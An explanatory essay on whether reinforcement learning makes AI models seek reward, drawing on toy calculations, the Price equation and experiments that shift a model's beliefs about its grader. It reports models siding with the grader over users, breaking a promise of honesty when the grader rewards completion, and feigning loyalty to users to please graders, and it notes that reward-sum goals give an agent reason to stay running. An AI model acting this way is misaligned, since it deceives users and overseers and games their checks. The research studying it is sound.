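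Turner also asked why an untrained agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. This objection is stronger for agents that start from random parameters than for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he hadn't understood this earlier, and that reinforcement learning might well strengthen thoughts about reward.

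*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts the narrower claim that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. But the researchers who design those methods do want high rewards, and they keep the methods that achieve them. The post therefore predicts that a maze agent trained with the particularly powerful method Dreamer would look more like a maximiser of the cheese reward. A commenter doubted that this selection by researchers was strong enough to produce policies that pursue reward.

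De Font-Reaulx replies that an agent that never stops learning needs a metric to weigh its present targets against possible better ones. Suppose a robot has one pump that works 60 per cent of the time and another that it has never tried. To decide how many times to try the new pump, it has to compare the possible gain with the water it may lose.

The robot needs some quantity for this comparison, but it could use the number of full tanks instead of reward. De Font-Reaulx's later account of reward in people and animals, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), also separates the signal from the target. It proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity called "basic value", much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. An agent of this kind has no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because doing so would only give it misleading evidence.

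The same account allows for failure when the signal doesn't match basic value. If basic value depended on healthy eating but the signal responded to sugar, the agent's estimates would come to favor the wrong foods. The argument also has limited force for today's language models, since developers usually fix their parameters before release. During training, the learning algorithm uses the reward to determine how to change the parameters, which doesn't require the model to have reward as a goal.

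### Why reward-seeking might spread

Predicting what training does to a network may be easier if we don't start by assuming that it has one goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a network in terms of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside it that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Some patterns are "X-seekers", which favour actions they predict will lead to X. But X can be as minor as closing an open bracket, so a system can contain many X-seekers without having a long-term goal. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that this vocabulary may suit language models better than the terms researchers now use, because it fits how training works.

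A pattern can spread even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 60 good and 40 bad. Forty of the good answers and ten of the bad ones begin with a plan, so half of all the answers do. Training then doubles the weight of every good answer. The answers that begin with a plan now have a weight of 90 out of 160, or about 56 per cent, although the reward depended only on quality. The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the change in a case like this as

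change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / mean of w,

where w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's weight, z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and Cov is their covariance. Here the change is 0.1/1.6, or 0.0625.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this first on a very small policy, stored as a table. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displays can't spread, so it matters whether a language model already has thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning starts.

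*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, hypothesizes that it is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own routine that works only there, while reasoning about reward works everywhere. At first, reasoning about reward has a thousandth of the weight of each routine. Training runs for 100 rounds, each in one environment, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that environment by 1.1.

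| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of reward-seeking, relative to a routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 |

With one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate, so reward-seeking never catches up. With ten environments, each routine grows for only ten of the 100 rounds, while reward-seeking grows in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a different toy model but gets a similar result. Even if reward-seeking starts out rarer, it can come to dominate if the environments are varied enough.

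This calculation would give the same result for any strategy that works everywhere, including "do what the user asked". Varied training tasks favour reward-seeking over narrow routines, but not over following instructions. For that, training needs tasks where the reward and the instructions conflict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make many similar motives plausible.

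### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do the task and a model whose goal is a good score act alike whenever the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers wrote synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. If both copies then write code with the quotation marks that their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over users'. The documents never described how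 AI models behaved, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

The design depends on the grader and users having conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that used the double quotation marks the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The researchers then applied it to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three aspects of style, the model increasingly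 sided with the grader as training went on. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little.

One test had higher stakes. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version, it was the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

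| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well, so it was not simply more dishonest than the early model. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task completed.

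Another experiment compared ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Turner's first claim, but they don't refute it, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly. They count a model as seeking reward if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out some unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and those about other parties.

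The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. The study was a project for a training course, so it carries less weight than the original, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way comes to follow its grader.

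Neither study shows whether a reward-seeking model has a target-state goal or a reward-sum goal. A grader typically scores one piece of work at a time, so the model's goal could be only to get a pass from the grader on the present task, which would be a target-state goal. Its goal could also be to get as much reward as possible over all its future tasks, which would be a reward-sum goal. Only a model with the reward-sum goal has a lasting reason to stay in operation and keep its grader running.

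### What competence reveals

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent competent at enough of their target-state goals, described earlier, must contain a model of its world that an observer could recover.

Their agent takes a goal as an input. The goals can have up to n steps, and the agent must achieve every one of them with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The world must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent's choices then determine every transition probability p to within

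√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with p = 0.9 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.04 if the agent achieves the best possible success rate and 0.06 if it achieves only half that rate.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to find out how often the robot's *fill* action works, without ever watching it fill the tank. We start with a full tank and give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can rest on the first step and then have at most k of its next ten attempts at filling succeed, or it can top up on the first step and then have more than k succeed. (The robot lets the tank drain between attempts.) The first action shows which bet the robot has taken:

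| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | top up |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | top up |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | rest |

The robot switches at k = 9, so we estimate that *fill* works nine times in ten. If it worked half the time, the robot would switch at k = 5. With longer goals, the bets involve more attempts and the estimate becomes more precise.

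To do well at goals that concern only the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. We therefore cannot infer that probability from how the agent pursues such goals. The same is true of many single tasks. The reward-sum tank robot, for example, should fill an empty tank whether *fill* works 90 per cent of the time or 10, so we could not infer the success rate from its behaviour.

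We can infer little from the theorem about what an agent wants. The goals in it are instructions from outside, and an agent could follow them very well without having any goal of its own beyond following them. The world model is equally useful for either kind of goal, because anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the best policy for reaching a target or for collecting a reward. If the world contains a grader, a model of that world would let the agent work out how to get high scores from the grader, but the theorem gives no reason to think the agent would try.

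The theorem also doesn't establish where in the network the model is, or whether the agent uses it when it acts. It excludes worlds with absorbing states, which an agent can't leave once it enters them, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions in every world it covers and still be badly mistaken about what happens when someone switches it off.

### Observations that would tell the goals apart

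There are two separate things to find out about a trained agent: whether it cares about the task or the score, and whether it wants to succeed once or to accumulate as much as it can. For an agent that writes software, the possibilities predict different behaviour:

| What the agent is after | After success | If it could have a longer episode | If it could score well without doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
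| Finishing this task | stops | no use for it | declines |
| Doing as much useful work as possible | looks for more work | wants it | declines |
| A pass on this task | stops once the grader is satisfied | no use for it | accepts |
| As much score as possible | looks for more graded work | wants it | accepts |
| Nothing in particular; it follows a routine | finishes the routine | behaves much as before | depends on what the situation resembles |

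Testing which kind of goal an agent has requires care, because an agent that keeps working after it succeeds may have the goal of accumulating something, be uncertain whether it has succeeded, or be indifferent between continuing and stopping. Giving it proof of success would help rule out uncertainty. Adding a small penalty for each further action would help rule out indifference, since an indifferent agent would then stop.

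For longer episodes, the test could let the agent build a tool that takes time to make but speeds up later work. Suppose the agent can complete one unit of work per step, or spend three steps building the tool and then complete two units per step. Over five steps, building the tool yields four units instead of five. Over ten steps, it yields 14 instead of ten. An agent that wants as much work done as possible should start building the tool when we tell it that it has more than six steps, but one that needs only three units shouldn't build it however long the episode is.

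Turner's test for the last column counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late stage of the o3 run. A user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. They chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. In their targeted tests, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs.

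A capable model may recognise such a choice as a test. In one of the transcripts, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. Its action looked like loyalty to users, but its aim was to satisfy the graders. This is why Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

Instructions also make it harder to tell what goal a trained system has. A language model asked to fix one fault temporarily has an achievement goal, and one asked for the highest score it can get has something closer to a reward-sum goal. If it does as asked in both cases, we learn only that it follows instructions. We learn more when its behaviour departs from the instructions in a consistent direction, as with the agents that kept working on faults they had already fixed and stopped early when asked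 to maximise a score. Those departures fit the last row of the table better than any other row.

### A list of live hypotheses

*What goals will AIs have?* considers an imagined system called Agent-3, which developers train around 2027 with large amounts of reinforcement learning on varied tasks. In early 2025, three people estimated how likely each of the following was to feature prominently in a true account of its goals. The estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because several of these possibilities can be true at once.

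| Hypothesis | Daniel | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever training would reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as roles absorbed from fiction about AI | 50% | 90% | 50% |
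| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The three forecasters disagree most about whether a system will end up pursuing the written specification, the intended goals or reward itself. For each of these, the highest estimate is between about three and ten times the lowest. All three put the chance that a system will have different goals in different situations at 80 per cent or more. The cheese-seeking network is a small example, since it went for the corner first and the cheese second. A language model might likewise follow its written rules where they are explicit and otherwise do whatever it predicts will score well.

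The post uses "goal" broadly enough to include principles such as "always be honest". One commenter thought this hides the most important question, which is whether the AI pursues outcomes or follows rules. The commenter argued that an AI trying to bring about a slightly wrong outcome might seek power to do so, while one following a slightly wrong rule of honesty would behave badly but not necessarily cause a disaster. The reply was that the question matters but most of the hypotheses don't settle it, and that under the first hypothesis the answer would depend on what the specification contains.

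Each of them could also involve either target states or sums of reward. In the post's hypothetical example, Agent-3 plays thousands of video games early in training and comes to like making score counters go up, so a counter added to its office software would distract it from its work. That goal has no natural end, but if the same games had taught it to like reaching the final screen, it would have a goal it could finish.
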